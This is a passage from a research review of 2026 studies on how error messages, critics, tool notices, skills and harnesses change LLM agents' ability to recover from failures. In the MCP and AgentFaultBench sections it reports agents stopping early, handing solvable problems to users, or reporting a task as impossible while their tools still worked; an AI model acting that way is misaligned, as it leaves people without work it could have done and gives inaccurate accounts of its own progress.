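More recent experiments keep the verdict fixed and vary only the message. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small models play 50 text adventure games. A model had four tries at a plan of up to four commands. In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command.

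| Message after a rejected plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the rejected command | 14 | 8 |
| Location and text of the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus commands the game would accept, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus acceptable commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

The first message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." The program counts from zero, so a reader who counts from one would wrongly suspect "go east". Quoting the rejected command removed this ambiguity, but it won only four more games for one model and one more for the other. Listing the commands the game would accept, which included taking the spork from the chest, produced the large gain. On a subset of 15 games, models that received only the command's number won no more with eight tries than with four.

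A concrete example of the failure can be as useful as a list of alternatives. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model answered questions about what a machine must do under its written requirements, and a logic solver checked the answers. The model's final accuracy was 55.4% without feedback, 58.5% with a generic rejection, 80.0% when the message listed the violated requirements, and 98.5% when it also described a situation in which the answer would violate them.

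*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) found less benefit from counterexamples in code repair. A written diagnosis worked better than the source code of a counterexample generator in ten of twelve settings, and adding that code to the diagnosis did not consistently help. But the solver received the generator's code rather than the counterexample itself, which would have been easier to use. About half of one judge model's reviews and almost three quarters of another's did not include a generator.

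More detailed compiler messages also generally help models more, with exceptions. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) planted one type error in each of 60 programs, such as using a tree where the program needs a number. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B repaired 41.7% of them when the message usually gave only the two conflicting types, 47.8% when it also gave the place where the compiler detected the conflict, and 52.8% when it listed every expression involved. With the type checker switched off and only failing tests as feedback, the model repaired 33.5%.

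Compilers often detect a conflict somewhere other than where the programmer made the mistake. The reported line was the wrong one to change in 21 of the 60 programs. On one program, the model succeeded in nine of ten runs when it was given little more than the conflicting types, but in only one of ten when it was also given the location. Krishnamurthi and Flatt noticed no connection between success and the distance from the reported line to the real mistake, so misleading locations may not be the cause. They did not explain reversals like this one.

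The message made much less difference for a stronger model. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 93% to 96% of the programs whichever kind of feedback it received, even when that was only the failing tests. When the researchers made the task harder by replacing all the names in the programs with meaningless letters, it repaired 54% to 70%, depending on the feedback.

### Whether the message has to match the failure

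A detailed error message might help because it describes this particular failure, or because it contains text that would be useful after any failure. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by giving the solver a message from a different failure as a control.

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) studied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. For each problem, they took one failed proof and sampled four new attempts from the same model with different information in the prompt. Some prompts included wrong error messages, which came from other problems but were similar in length and type. The table gives the number of problems that the models solved at least once.

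| What the prompt added to the problem | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The same, plus notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and a wrong error message | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and correct error message, no proof | 41 | 30 |
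| Notice and a wrong error message, no proof | 47 | 32 |

When Qwen saw the failed proof, adding the correct error message helped it solve 22 more problems and adding a wrong one helped it solve 9 more, so it helped for the message to match the proof. But the correct message only made up for the harm of showing the failed proof, since Qwen did at least as well with a fresh attempt. When Qwen didn't see the failed proof, correct messages had no clear advantage over wrong ones.

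The damage seems related to copying. With its own failed proof in the prompt, Qwen reproduced it exactly in 16.6% of new attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When Li and Li instead showed the models a failed proof of another theorem, the copying almost stopped, and Qwen solved 42 problems and DeepSeek-Prover 33. Showing a model its failed proof along with an accurate error report can therefore do more harm than the report does good.

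The two models also differed in how well they could use the messages. Most of Qwen's gain came from 50 problems where the failed proof used obsolete Lean 3 syntax. The messages exposed this syntax, and Qwen could often replace it. DeepSeek-Prover's messages often concerned names that had since changed in Lean's mathematical library. A message that a name is unknown is accurate, but it doesn't help much if the solver has never seen the new name. Li and Li suggest that this may partly explain DeepSeek-Prover's weak response.

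İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found a similar pattern in much smaller code models. In 290 cases where eight earlier programs had all failed, the models produced 26 solutions when shown a failed program with facts from running the tests, 11 when shown one with generic bullet points in the same format, and 8 when shown the failed program alone. But fresh attempts also produced 26. The advantage of real facts over generic bullet points is uncertain, since it reversed in a small additional sample.

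In other cases, a message written for a different failure works just as well. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a model write programs for a simulated robot arm. They reset the scene after each failure and used a fixed table to match each type of failure to a short instruction, such as to grasp an object before lifting it. Within five retries, the model recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures with the matching instruction, 86.1% with one for a different failure and 68.3% with none. The instructions probably worked as general advice about the task. A fixed set of guidance was useful even before the first failure, although Aphale and Singh changed another part of the prompt at the same time.

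General advice can be wrong for a particular task, however. When the robot failed to grasp an object, the program returned an instruction to hold it at the centre. In one task, the robot had to hold a nut by the rim. The program correctly detected the failed grasp, but its instruction lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

Repair can still beat fresh attempts. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a Lean prover designed to revise its own proofs, which performed significantly worse when its developers removed the compiler's messages. With 32 runs of up to five revisions each, it solved 92.7% of a benchmark, slightly more than it solved with 8,192 attempts and no revision. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), a test of writing programs together with proofs that they are correct, one of Google's Gemini models nearly tripled its pass rate in the language Dafny over 15 rounds of feedback, but that rise includes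 the benefit of extra attempts. The researchers did compare repair with fresh attempts at equal compute for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and found that repair was not significantly better and was often worse.

Whether repair helps also depends on the kind of error. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) gives the example of an earlier prover that built its proof on a false intermediate claim. Each error message from Lean accurately described a fault in the latest version, but the prover kept patching the same plan when it needed to abandon it. Fresh attempts with the same computing budget found a valid proof.

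### Messages for a reader with a terminal

A verifier's message can also fail because its author wrote it for a different reader. Many agents now use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and MCP servers often pass on error messages written for programmers. A programmer, or a coding agent with a terminal, can run a command or edit a settings file, but an agent in a chat application may only be able to call the server's tools. The server cannot detect which kind of reader will receive its message.

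For *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers. Of these, 949 included a next step, and half of those steps were right only under conditions that the server could not observe. For login and credential errors, 62 of 67 steps required a terminal command, a settings change or a visit to a web page. For rate limits, which cap how often a user may call a service, 20 of 30 steps were to wait and retry, and none specified which call to repeat.

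Xu and Wu then tested how agents respond to such messages. They replayed simulated tasks up to a chosen tool call, made that call fail and returned one of six error texts. The 168 scenarios covered seven types of failure, 24 for each type. Five OpenAI models attempted every scenario three times with each error text, for a total of 15,120 trials. An agent counted as recovered if, at the end of its turn, every service was in the state that the correct calls would have produced.

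The error messages ranged from "Operation failed" to a true statement of the cause, alone or followed by a next step. The table shows average recovery for the three types of failure where the message made a large difference.

| Error text | Expired credentials | Rate limit | Missing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed" | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Cause alone | 82% | 5% | 0% |
| Cause and a correct but general step | 84% | 6% | 28% |
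| Cause and the tool to call | 84% | 88% | 53% |
| Cause and the wrong tool to call | 81% | 66% | 0% |
| Cause and a step the agent cannot take | 45% | 8% | 0% |

### Expired credentials

When a login had expired, agents could recover by calling the login tool with credentials from earlier in the conversation and then repeating the failed call. Knowing the cause raised recovery from 61% to 82%. Adding "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", a terminal command from one of the surveyed servers, lowered recovery to 45%. Most agents then stopped, even though they still knew the cause and had the login tool.

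GPT-5.5 lost 18 points, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 35 and GPT-6 Sol lost 39. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the test, fell from 75% to 6%, while the smallest GPT-6 model, Luna, lost 26 points. In 48 of the 68 trials where Astra made no repair, it left the problem to the user, for example by asking them to sign in again.

Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally, and point to similar descriptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance for developers. This fits the results, but the experiment did not test it, and all five models came from one company. The scoring also counts a request to the user as a complete failure. Such a request ends the task for an agent working unattended, but it may do little harm in a chat, where the user can reconnect in a few seconds.

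The command was also less appropriate in the experiment than on its original server. In the scenario whose texts Xu and Wu print in full, the failed tool creates support tickets, but the command belongs to a server for Reddit. Even a programmer with a terminal could not have used it to fix the ticket service, and Xu and Wu classify the command as an incorrect step. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to an impossible instruction than of how they respond to a fully correct message meant for someone else. A correct command might have stopped even more agents, because they would have had less reason to distrust it.

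### Rate limits and the right response to them

Stating the true cause of a rate-limit error did far more harm than including the terminal command in a credentials error. Agents that read only "Operation failed" often repeated the call and recovered in 59% of trials, while those told they had reached a rate limit usually stopped and recovered in 5%. When the message also said "Wait before retrying.", agents recovered in 6%.

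These scores favour agents that simply retried, because the test enforced no wait and the same call succeeded immediately. Not knowing about the limit could therefore help an agent do well. On a real service, an immediate retry would probably fail again, and these agents had no clock to time a wait. Web standards also treat a rate limit as a reason to stop sending requests. An agent that stops and informs the user may be behaving properly, even though it fails this test.

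Telling agents to wait and then call a specific tool again raised recovery to 88%. The improvement seems to come from the instruction to repeat the call, since agents could not wait and recovery was 66% even when the message named the wrong tool. Repeating a call is not always safe, however. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a timeout does not show whether an action went through, so a second call could place the same order twice. Xu and Wu's scenarios did not carry this risk because the failed call never reached the service.

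An experiment with real waits shows that stopping can still be the wrong choice. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents file issues and reports in a working installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects, and injected errors that included rate limits of one and five seconds. The software that carried out the agents' calls handled the waiting. An agent that tried to finish too early received either advice about the unfinished steps or a neutral reminder that it could take another turn.

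GPT-4o mini completed 142 of 216 tasks with the neutral reminder and 124 with the advice. On 20 tasks, all involving rate limits, it succeeded only with the reminder. In each of those, the agent that got the advice reported that it could not finish and made no further calls, although its tools were still available. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked, which may have caused this, but Gupta could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the message. In a separate experiment, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol lost 7.9 points with the advice, and all the losses followed bursts of server errors instead of rate limits.

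### Faults in the agent's own call

The wording of the error message barely mattered for the other four types of failure in Xu and Wu's experiment: a value in the wrong format, a missing required field, the wrong tool, and a reference to something that did not exist. Average recovery ranged from 79% to 99% across these types, and with every message it was within four percentage points of recovery with "Operation failed". Even a message containing a terminal command that the agent could not run did almost no harm.

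Xu and Wu's explanation is that the agent can see its own call. If it passed "40 gallons" where the tool takes a number, the mistake is visible in the conversation regardless of the error message. An expired login is not visible there, so the agent depends on the message. This distinction is useful, but the researchers planted easy mistakes in otherwise correct calls. An agent that writes "40 gallons" because it believes the tool accepts units may need a better explanation than one that finds a strange value in its history.

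### Two remedies

A server's developer can replace the step with a call to one of the server's tools, which every kind of reader can make. For expired credentials, naming the login tool gave 84% recovery, hardly better than stating the cause alone, but the agents needed slightly fewer tool calls. The benefit was much larger for rate limits, where naming the call to repeat raised recovery from 6% to 88%, and for missing permissions, where naming the login tool gave 53%, compared with 28% for "Please re-authorize to continue."

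The developer of an agent usually can't rewrite other people's servers but can edit the servers' messages before the agent reads them. Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna delete every sentence about what to do next and keep the sentences about what went wrong. When credentials had expired, this raised recovery from 45% to 82%, and deleting a correct step lowered recovery by less than two points. Real messages are messier than the test messages, and among 764 from the survey, the filter removed the step from 752 but left the rest unchanged in only 548.

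Where a message appears in the conversation can also matter. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call and its error in view and added a new user turn with guidance to retry, change the call or stop. This raised success on visible tool errors by 14.2 points for small open models and 10.5 for larger ones, but not on a second benchmark. Part of the gain comes from the guidance rather than its position, and the guidance depends on the software classifying the error correctly.

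Deleting the next step from error messages is a poor remedy for rate limits and missing permissions, where agents that saw only the cause almost never recovered. It could also make credential errors harder to fix. In the survey, 62 credential messages gave a step that the agent couldn't take with its tools, and only 12 of them came from servers that had a tool for making the repair. In the other 50 cases, the agent has to hand the problem to the user, who may need the command that the filter removed.

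## Accurate warnings that disrupt agents which would have succeeded

A tool's error message reaches an agent after a call has failed, but a critic can monitor the agent as it works and warn it when failure looks likely. The warning may interrupt an agent that was about to succeed.

### A good predictor that lowered success

In February 2026, researchers described an "intervention paradox", in which a critic can predict an agent's failures well and still make the agent fail more often. Their critic, a small language model, estimated at each step how likely the agent was to fail and usually intervened when its estimate reached 60%. It had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94, meaning that it ranks a random failing case as riskier than a random successful one 94% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. AUROC measures only ranking, not how many false alarms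 a critic raises at a particular threshold.

When the critic intervened, the software either added a warning to the agent's context or rolled the agent back to choose again. The warning was that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure" and that the agent should reconsider. The researchers tried both responses with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, for four versions in total. They ran three agents three times on each of 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

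| Agent | Success without critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |

MiniMax lost 26 points even with the best version. The share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. One warning could lead to others until the agent ran out of steps. Qwen, for example, immediately identified the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*, but after a warning it searched instead of answering. The search triggered another warning, and Qwen used all 18 steps without giving an answer.

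### Recoveries minus disruptions

Whether a critic helps depends on three rates:

- *p* is the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic.
- *r*, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic.
- *d*, the disruption rate, is the share of the agent's unaided successes that become failures with the critic.

The critic adds *pr* successes and removes (1 − *p*)*d*, so the change in the success rate is

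*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

The two terms are equal when *p*(*r* + *d*) = *d*. The critic therefore helps only if *p* is above *d*/(*r* + *d*).

In one run of the 100 questions without the critic, Qwen answered 58 correctly and failed 42. The critic turned 7 of the failures into successes and 11 of the successes into failures, so *r* = 0.17 and *d* = 0.19. Qwen's failure rate of 0.42 was below the break-even rate of 0.53, so the critic lowered success by four percentage points.

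The same researchers also ran a pilot on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that agents usually fail. With *r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56, the break-even failure rate is 0.56/0.68, or about 0.82. The agent's failure rate was 0.89, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 points. The critic disrupted more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, but those were only 11% of all runs. If the failure rate had been 0.36, like MiniMax's on HotPotQA, the same *r* and *d* would have lowered success by 32 points.

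In the full ALFWorld test, Qwen's success rate rose from 5.8% to between 6.9% and 8.6%, a smaller gain than predicted from the pilot. A pilot of 50 tasks with an 11% success rate has only five or six successes per run, so its estimate of *d* is rough.

The formula can also reveal inconsistent figures. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) reports that a reviewer model, which checked an agent's tool calls before they ran, corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct responses. Those rates give a break-even failure rate of 24%. The agent failed only about 9% to 15% of the time, so the reviewer should have lowered its accuracy, yet accuracy rose. Elsewhere the paper defines both rates as shares of all test cases, but a reviewer can't correct errors in 36.8% of cases if the agent makes errors in at most about 15%.

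### False alarms and correct warnings

By definition, a disruption happens only to an agent that would have succeeded without the warning, so the critic was wrong to expect failure. The warning's wording was still defensible, because "may lead to task failure" only expresses a risk.

False alarms were common despite the high AUROC. In the run where Qwen would have failed 42 of 100 questions unaided, the critic intervened at least three times on 78. At least 36 of the 58 questions that Qwen could answer unaided must therefore have received three or more interventions, although some of these came after the first had changed what Qwen was doing. With random interventions at the same rate, Qwen's success rate was 49%, only slightly below the 51% it achieved with the critic.

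All the disruptions on HotPotQA involved questions the agent would otherwise have answered within its first two steps. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen correctly answered "Gweilo". After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the required English spelling and failed.

To estimate the effect of correct warnings alone, the researchers calculated what would happen if they intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail. Success would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. This analysis could not have shown a fall, since a failed run can't get worse on a pass-or-fail measure. But if correct warnings raised MiniMax's success by 4 points and it still fell by 26 overall, false alarms must have lowered it by about 30. The whole fall on HotPotQA therefore comes from warnings that were wrong about the outcome, so the experiment is not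 evidence that correct warnings lower success.

Correct warnings helped little. MiniMax failed 36% of the questions, and correct warnings would have rescued only about one in nine of those failures. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have gained 11 points. Both figures assume perfect knowledge of which runs succeed, and the second attempt requires a full extra run, but they suggest that MiniMax benefited less from a correct warning than from a second attempt.

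### Generic, absent and explanatory warnings

Most of Qwen's losses occurred even when the software intervened without adding any text, so the wording of the warning does not explain them. Qwen scored 57.0% without a critic, 52.0% or 53.7% with a text-free intervention, depending on its type, and 49.7% or 54.7% with the generic warning. GLM scored two or three points higher with the warning than without it. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more, so the wording may have made no difference to either agent.

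The researchers then replaced the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. After a false alarm, the model had to explain an error that did not exist, so this experiment does not test correct explanations. The template also began with "STOP" and urged the agent to try a different approach, which would make a false alarm more damaging.

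In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested explanations more directly by restoring a coding agent to the same point in a task and changing only the critique it received.

| Critique | Recovered | Broke tests that had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| Generic, similar length and style | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Wrong direction | 25.6% | 18.9% |

The generic critique was hardly better than none, while the full critique raised recovery by 23.1 points. A critique that stated only the direction the agent should take raised it by 15.6 points, and one that stated only the evidence of the problem raised it by 4.9. The agent had been trained to write and follow such critiques, so other agents might benefit less. The misleading critique did harm, but it was false, so it is not an example of accurate but mismatched feedback.

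### True information that disrupts

Accurate information can also disrupt an agent when nobody has predicted that it will fail. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, studied 93 ALFWorld tasks that their agent, Qwen3-14B, completed unaided. They copied each run partway through, let one copy continue, and showed the other an up-to-date description of its surroundings. The description was correct and the agent already had the information in it, but 6 of the 93 runs that received it failed.

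In another set of 67 tasks, showing the agent the correct description reduced the number of successes by a net 6. The same interruption with the description hidden reduced it by 4, and asking the agent to reconsider its plan reduced it by 10, so the interruption itself may account for much of the harm. The numbers are small, but random variation between runs is unlikely to explain them because the agent always chose its most likely next word and both copies started from the same state.

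Xiao and colleagues had chosen the 93 tasks because the agent succeeded at them unaided, so the information could only preserve or reduce its success rate. When they added the tasks that the agent had failed unaided, the information caused 6 disruptions and 2 recoveries in 106 tasks. In a second set of 100 tasks, the net change was zero. The experiment shows that redundant true information can make an agent fail, but not that it lowers success on average.

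Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, found that more elaborate help also disrupted agents. They replayed 1,864 runs and intervened at every step except the last, which produced about 82,000 continuations. The agent received a prompt to reflect, a critique, a next action from a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, all four kinds of help lowered the average score of runs that had originally succeeded. The largest drop was 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the drop may be chance if successful runs sometimes fail when repeated without help. The help was also not necessarily correct.

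The signals that best predicted failure were not the best at identifying the steps where intervening helped. Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured effects of intervening and limited the share of successful runs it could disturb. The monitor improved results in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average.

### Notices about silent tool failures

Sometimes a tool fails silently, returning bad data in the expected format, such as a negative price. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns rules from normal tool results, such as that prices are positive, and adds a notice when a result breaks one. The notice identifies the suspect result and the broken rule, and lists tools that might help the agent recover. The agent still sees the original result and can ignore the notice.

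One study planted faults in 80 multi-step tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark and tested four models. The notices raised success from 10.9% to 28.1%, rescuing 62 of the 285 runs that failed without them and disrupting 7 of the 35 that succeeded. The agents failed unaided about as often as the agent in the ALFWorld pilot, so the two cases differ mainly in the recovery rate *r* and the disruption rate *d*.

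| | Critic's warning (ALFWorld pilot) | Notice of a tool failure (ToolMaze) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided failure rate, *p* | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Recovery rate, *r* | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Disruption rate, *d* | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Break-even failure rate | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Change in success | +4.5 points (predicted) | +17.2 points (measured) |

About two thirds of the notices' advantage comes from more recoveries and the rest from fewer disruptions. The agents and tasks also differed, so the messages may not explain all of the advantage. But the critic only predicted failure, while the notice identified what was wrong and what to do instead.

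The list of tools seems to have mattered more than the description of the fault. In a later test with two of the models, agents completed 29 of 114 tasks without a notice and 30 when every tool result came with a general caution that it might be unreliable. When the caution also listed recovery tools, they completed 43. In a separate comparison, agents given the list did about as well with a general caution as with a specific description of the fault, although the experiment could have missed a difference of up to 18 points. Similarly, agents recovered from rate-limit errors far more often when the message named the tool to call.

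The general caution followed every tool result, including sound ones, so it was often a false alarm. It did not lower overall success, perhaps because it concerned the tool's output rather than the agent's own decision. The agents also failed about three quarters of these tasks unaided, so there were few successes to disrupt.

The notices helped much less when agents usually succeeded despite the fault. Panthi and Abdelfattah planted two kinds of fault in the same 50 customer-service tasks for a simulated retailer. When an order had an impossible status, one model completed 6 tasks without the notice and 20 with it, with no disruptions. When an order's amounts did not add up, the same model completed 35 tasks with or without the notice, because 9 recoveries and 9 disruptions canceled out.

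Those 9 disruptions are better evidence than anything in the HotPotQA experiment that correct warnings can derail an agent, because the researchers had planted the fault and the order data really were wrong. Some may be due to chance, since the model and the simulated customer can behave differently in each run. If the notice caused all 9, it disrupted about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, enough to cancel out a 60% recovery rate.

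## Agents: matching the repair to the failure

Besides telling an agent what went wrong, an overseer can rewrite its standing instructions, change the software around it or replace its model. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, compared these repairs in more than 700,000 runs on nine benchmarks and tested whether the cause of a failure predicts which repair will work.

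### Skills, harnesses and stronger models

A *skill* in this study is a set of written instructions that the agent receives with every task. People wrote some, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, wrote the others from training examples or records of its own runs.

A *harness* is the software that connects the model to its task. Jin and colleagues built four, each adding something to the one before:

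- The minimal harness passes on the benchmark's own prompt.
- The format harness also requires a standard form for answers and tool calls.
- The error-message harness also returns errors to the agent and allows up to three retries.
- The revision harness also asks the agent to revise its work once, without saying whether it was right.

The researchers could also give the agent more time, turns and tokens, or replace Qwen with a stronger model such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

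Of these repairs, only the error messages are feedback in the ordinary sense, because they respond to what the agent did in a particular attempt. A skill's content is the same whatever the agent got wrong, and a stronger model replaces the agent instead of correcting it.

### Replaying labelled failures

To test the match between causes and repairs, Jin and colleagues collected tasks that Qwen had failed with the format harness and no skill. They labelled each failure with the earliest cause that the record of the run supported. They also decided which repair matched each cause before looking at how any repair had performed.

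They expected a skill to fix procedural failures, where the agent failed to follow a required step or rule. They chose the error-message harness for execution failures, including failed tool calls, actions on the wrong item and badly formatted answers, and a stronger model for capability failures, such as missing facts. The table shows the share of failed tasks that succeeded under each repair.

| Cause | Failures | Same set-up again | Skill | Error messages | Larger budget | Stronger model |
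|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 53 | 9.4% | 20.8% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 37.7% |
| Execution | 428 | 4.3% | 18.4% | 33.5% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Capability | 267 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 65.5% |

The chosen repair beat the average of the other three by 9.58 points for execution failures and by 64.54 points for capability failures. For procedural failures the difference was 3.77 points, which could easily be due to chance.

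The stronger model did best in every row, so an overseer who can switch to one may not need to know the cause. The labels were more useful for an overseer who has to keep the same model. Among repairs that kept the same model, error messages beat the next best repair for execution failures by 15 points. The skill fixed 11 of the 53 procedural failures, while rerunning the agent fixed 5.

The procedural result is also a weak test of skills in general. All 53 failures came from one benchmark, where agents follow long operating procedures, and the skill was a few handwritten lines. A skill that Qwen optimised using its own scored runs did better on that benchmark as a whole, so it might have repaired more of these failures.

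In 59.7% of comparisons, no single repair led to success, even though the options included a stronger model.

### How much the labels add

The capability result is weaker support for diagnosis than it appears, because the diagnosis was trivial. All 267 failures came from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and a rule labelled every wrong answer a missing fact and every refusal a failure to answer. Anyone who knew which benchmark the agent had failed could have chosen the same repair. The rule also could not distinguish facts Qwen had never learned from facts it had failed to retrieve.

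Labels on the other benchmarks required more judgement and were less reliable. One author checked a sample and agreed with 119 of 120 SimpleQA labels but only 37 of 80 others. Many of these disagreements did not affect the choice of repair, which stayed the same in 51 of the 63 non-SimpleQA cases that were clear enough to judge.

To estimate how much labelling errors could have distorted the results, Jin and colleagues then repeatedly redrew the labels at the error rates they had observed. The advantage of error messages barely changed, at 9.89 points. The advantage of the stronger model fell from 64.54 to 34.8 points, which is still large. Another limitation is that 43.5% of the original failures had no label, and the same repairs helped less with those failures.

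### Supplying a missing fact

Missing knowledge can also be repaired without switching to a stronger model. In a separate experiment on 300 SimpleQA questions, Jin and colleagues kept Qwen and varied what they gave it.

| What Qwen received | Right answers | Wrong answers (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 5.0% | 263 |
| A skill listing facts from the training questions | 6.3% | 251 |
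| A skill saying to answer only from memory or else request a search | 2.0% | 45 |
| The same skill, with passages when Qwen requested them | 60.0% | 54 |
| Passages with every question, no skill | 72.0% | 34 |

The instruction to admit ignorance was sound and prevented most of the wrong answers, but it gave Qwen no information about where people were born. Accuracy rose only when Qwen received passages containing those facts. The passages came from pages that the benchmark's writers had cited as sources, so a real web search would probably help less.

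### Instructions that suit another model

A skill can also make an agent much worse. Qwen developed one skill for HotpotQA by revising the skill's instructions to raise its own score in training. Jin and colleagues then gave that skill to GPT-5.6 Sol in a version of the test that supplies the relevant paragraphs. The skill lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 62.0% to 13.6%.

The model could still produce correct answers, which appeared in 74.1% of its responses, compared with 76.8% before. But the skill led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts and checks, and the benchmark requires a short answer that matches the reference. A person might have found the answer in the worksheet, but a program that needed only the answer could not have used it.

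The score stayed at 12.2% with the error-message harness. This harness reported an error only when the answer field was missing or invalid. The worksheet was in the right place and had the right tags, so the agent never received a message.

Jin and colleagues describe the skill as overfitted to the model that built it. Their figures complicate this explanation because the skill also lowered Qwen's score, from 59.3% to 44.0%, and correct answers became rarer in Qwen's responses too. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored two points higher with the skill. Testing instructions on the model that wrote them therefore doesn't guarantee that they will help other models, and neither does a good result on one other model.

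Other skills became redundant when the harness changed. One skill, an 18-word instruction to give the shortest answer found in the text, raised Qwen's score on the SQuAD reading-comprehension test by 66.2 points with the minimal harness. It added only 2.2 points with the error-message harness, because that harness already made Qwen give short answers. A developer who tested the skill with one harness could badly misjudge its value with another.

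### From a visible error to a correct result

An error message can rescue a run only if the agent receives it, responds to it, fixes that error, and then completes the whole task correctly. Jin and colleagues measured these stages for Qwen with the error-message harness. The ranges in the table cover runs with different skills, and the last two columns are shares of the runs in which Qwen responded to an error.

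| Task | Runs with a visible error | Error fixed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 70–76% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Editing spreadsheets | 67–77% | 65–67% | 18–23% |
| Reading comprehension, no skill | 53% | 100% | 78% |

Qwen responded to every visible error on all three tasks, so the losses came after that first response. On the code benchmark, the best repair rate was 2%, or about two of 98 runs. Jin and colleagues attribute this to test results that showed a failure but not how to fix it, though Qwen may also have been too weak to write these programs. On the spreadsheet tasks, Qwen usually fixed the error it saw, but the rest of the workbook was often still wrong.

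In reading comprehension, at the opposite extreme, the error was nearly always a badly formatted answer. To fix it, the agent only had to return one short phrase between two tags, as the message told it to.

Many failures produce no error signal. In one of the procedural tasks, the agent made a payment although a required condition had not been met, and the software accepted it. A skill with an instruction to check the condition first prevented this, while the error-message harness had no error to relay. On reading comprehension, the harness fixed 76.9% of failures that had produced an error signal and 1.3% of those that had not.

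Across the seven benchmarks with pass-or-fail scores, the error-message harness recovered 8.5% of failures but disrupted 5.9% of successes. It combined error messages with retries, so we cannot tell from the study how much each contributed.

### Telling a robot what blocked it

A cleaner test of diagnosis holds the agent and the number of retries fixed and changes only what the agent learns about its failure. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with general-purpose models controlling a simulated robot arm. Its benchmark has 40 tasks, each with a hidden obstacle that makes the obvious approach fail. In one, the robot has to sort red and blue cubes into two boxes, but a nearly invisible lid covers the blue box.

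The researchers took failed first attempts at eight of the harder tasks. They gave a fresh copy of the same model the record of the failed attempt and one more try, with one of four levels of information. Each level included everything in the previous one, and they ran every case twice.

| What the agent learned | Claude Opus 5.5 (15 failures) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (18 failures) | GPT-6 Astra (14 failures) |
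|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43.3% | 27.8% | 28.6% |
| How far the result was from the goal | 53.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| The hidden physical cause | 93.3% | 61.1% | 71.4% |
| A repair that works | 83.3% | 58.3% | 85.7% |

The first row controls for the benefit of another try. Learning the cause more than doubled the recovery rate for all three models, although almost half of GPT-6 Astra's gain came from learning how far off the result was.

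The lid task shows how knowing the cause of a failure changed the agent's behaviour. When Opus retried knowing only that it had failed, the cube it was lowering stopped about two centimetres too high. Opus concluded that the cube had touched the wall of the box, so it moved the cube sideways and left the lid in place. A copy that knew about the lid pressed down with an empty gripper to find it, then pushed it off and completed the task.

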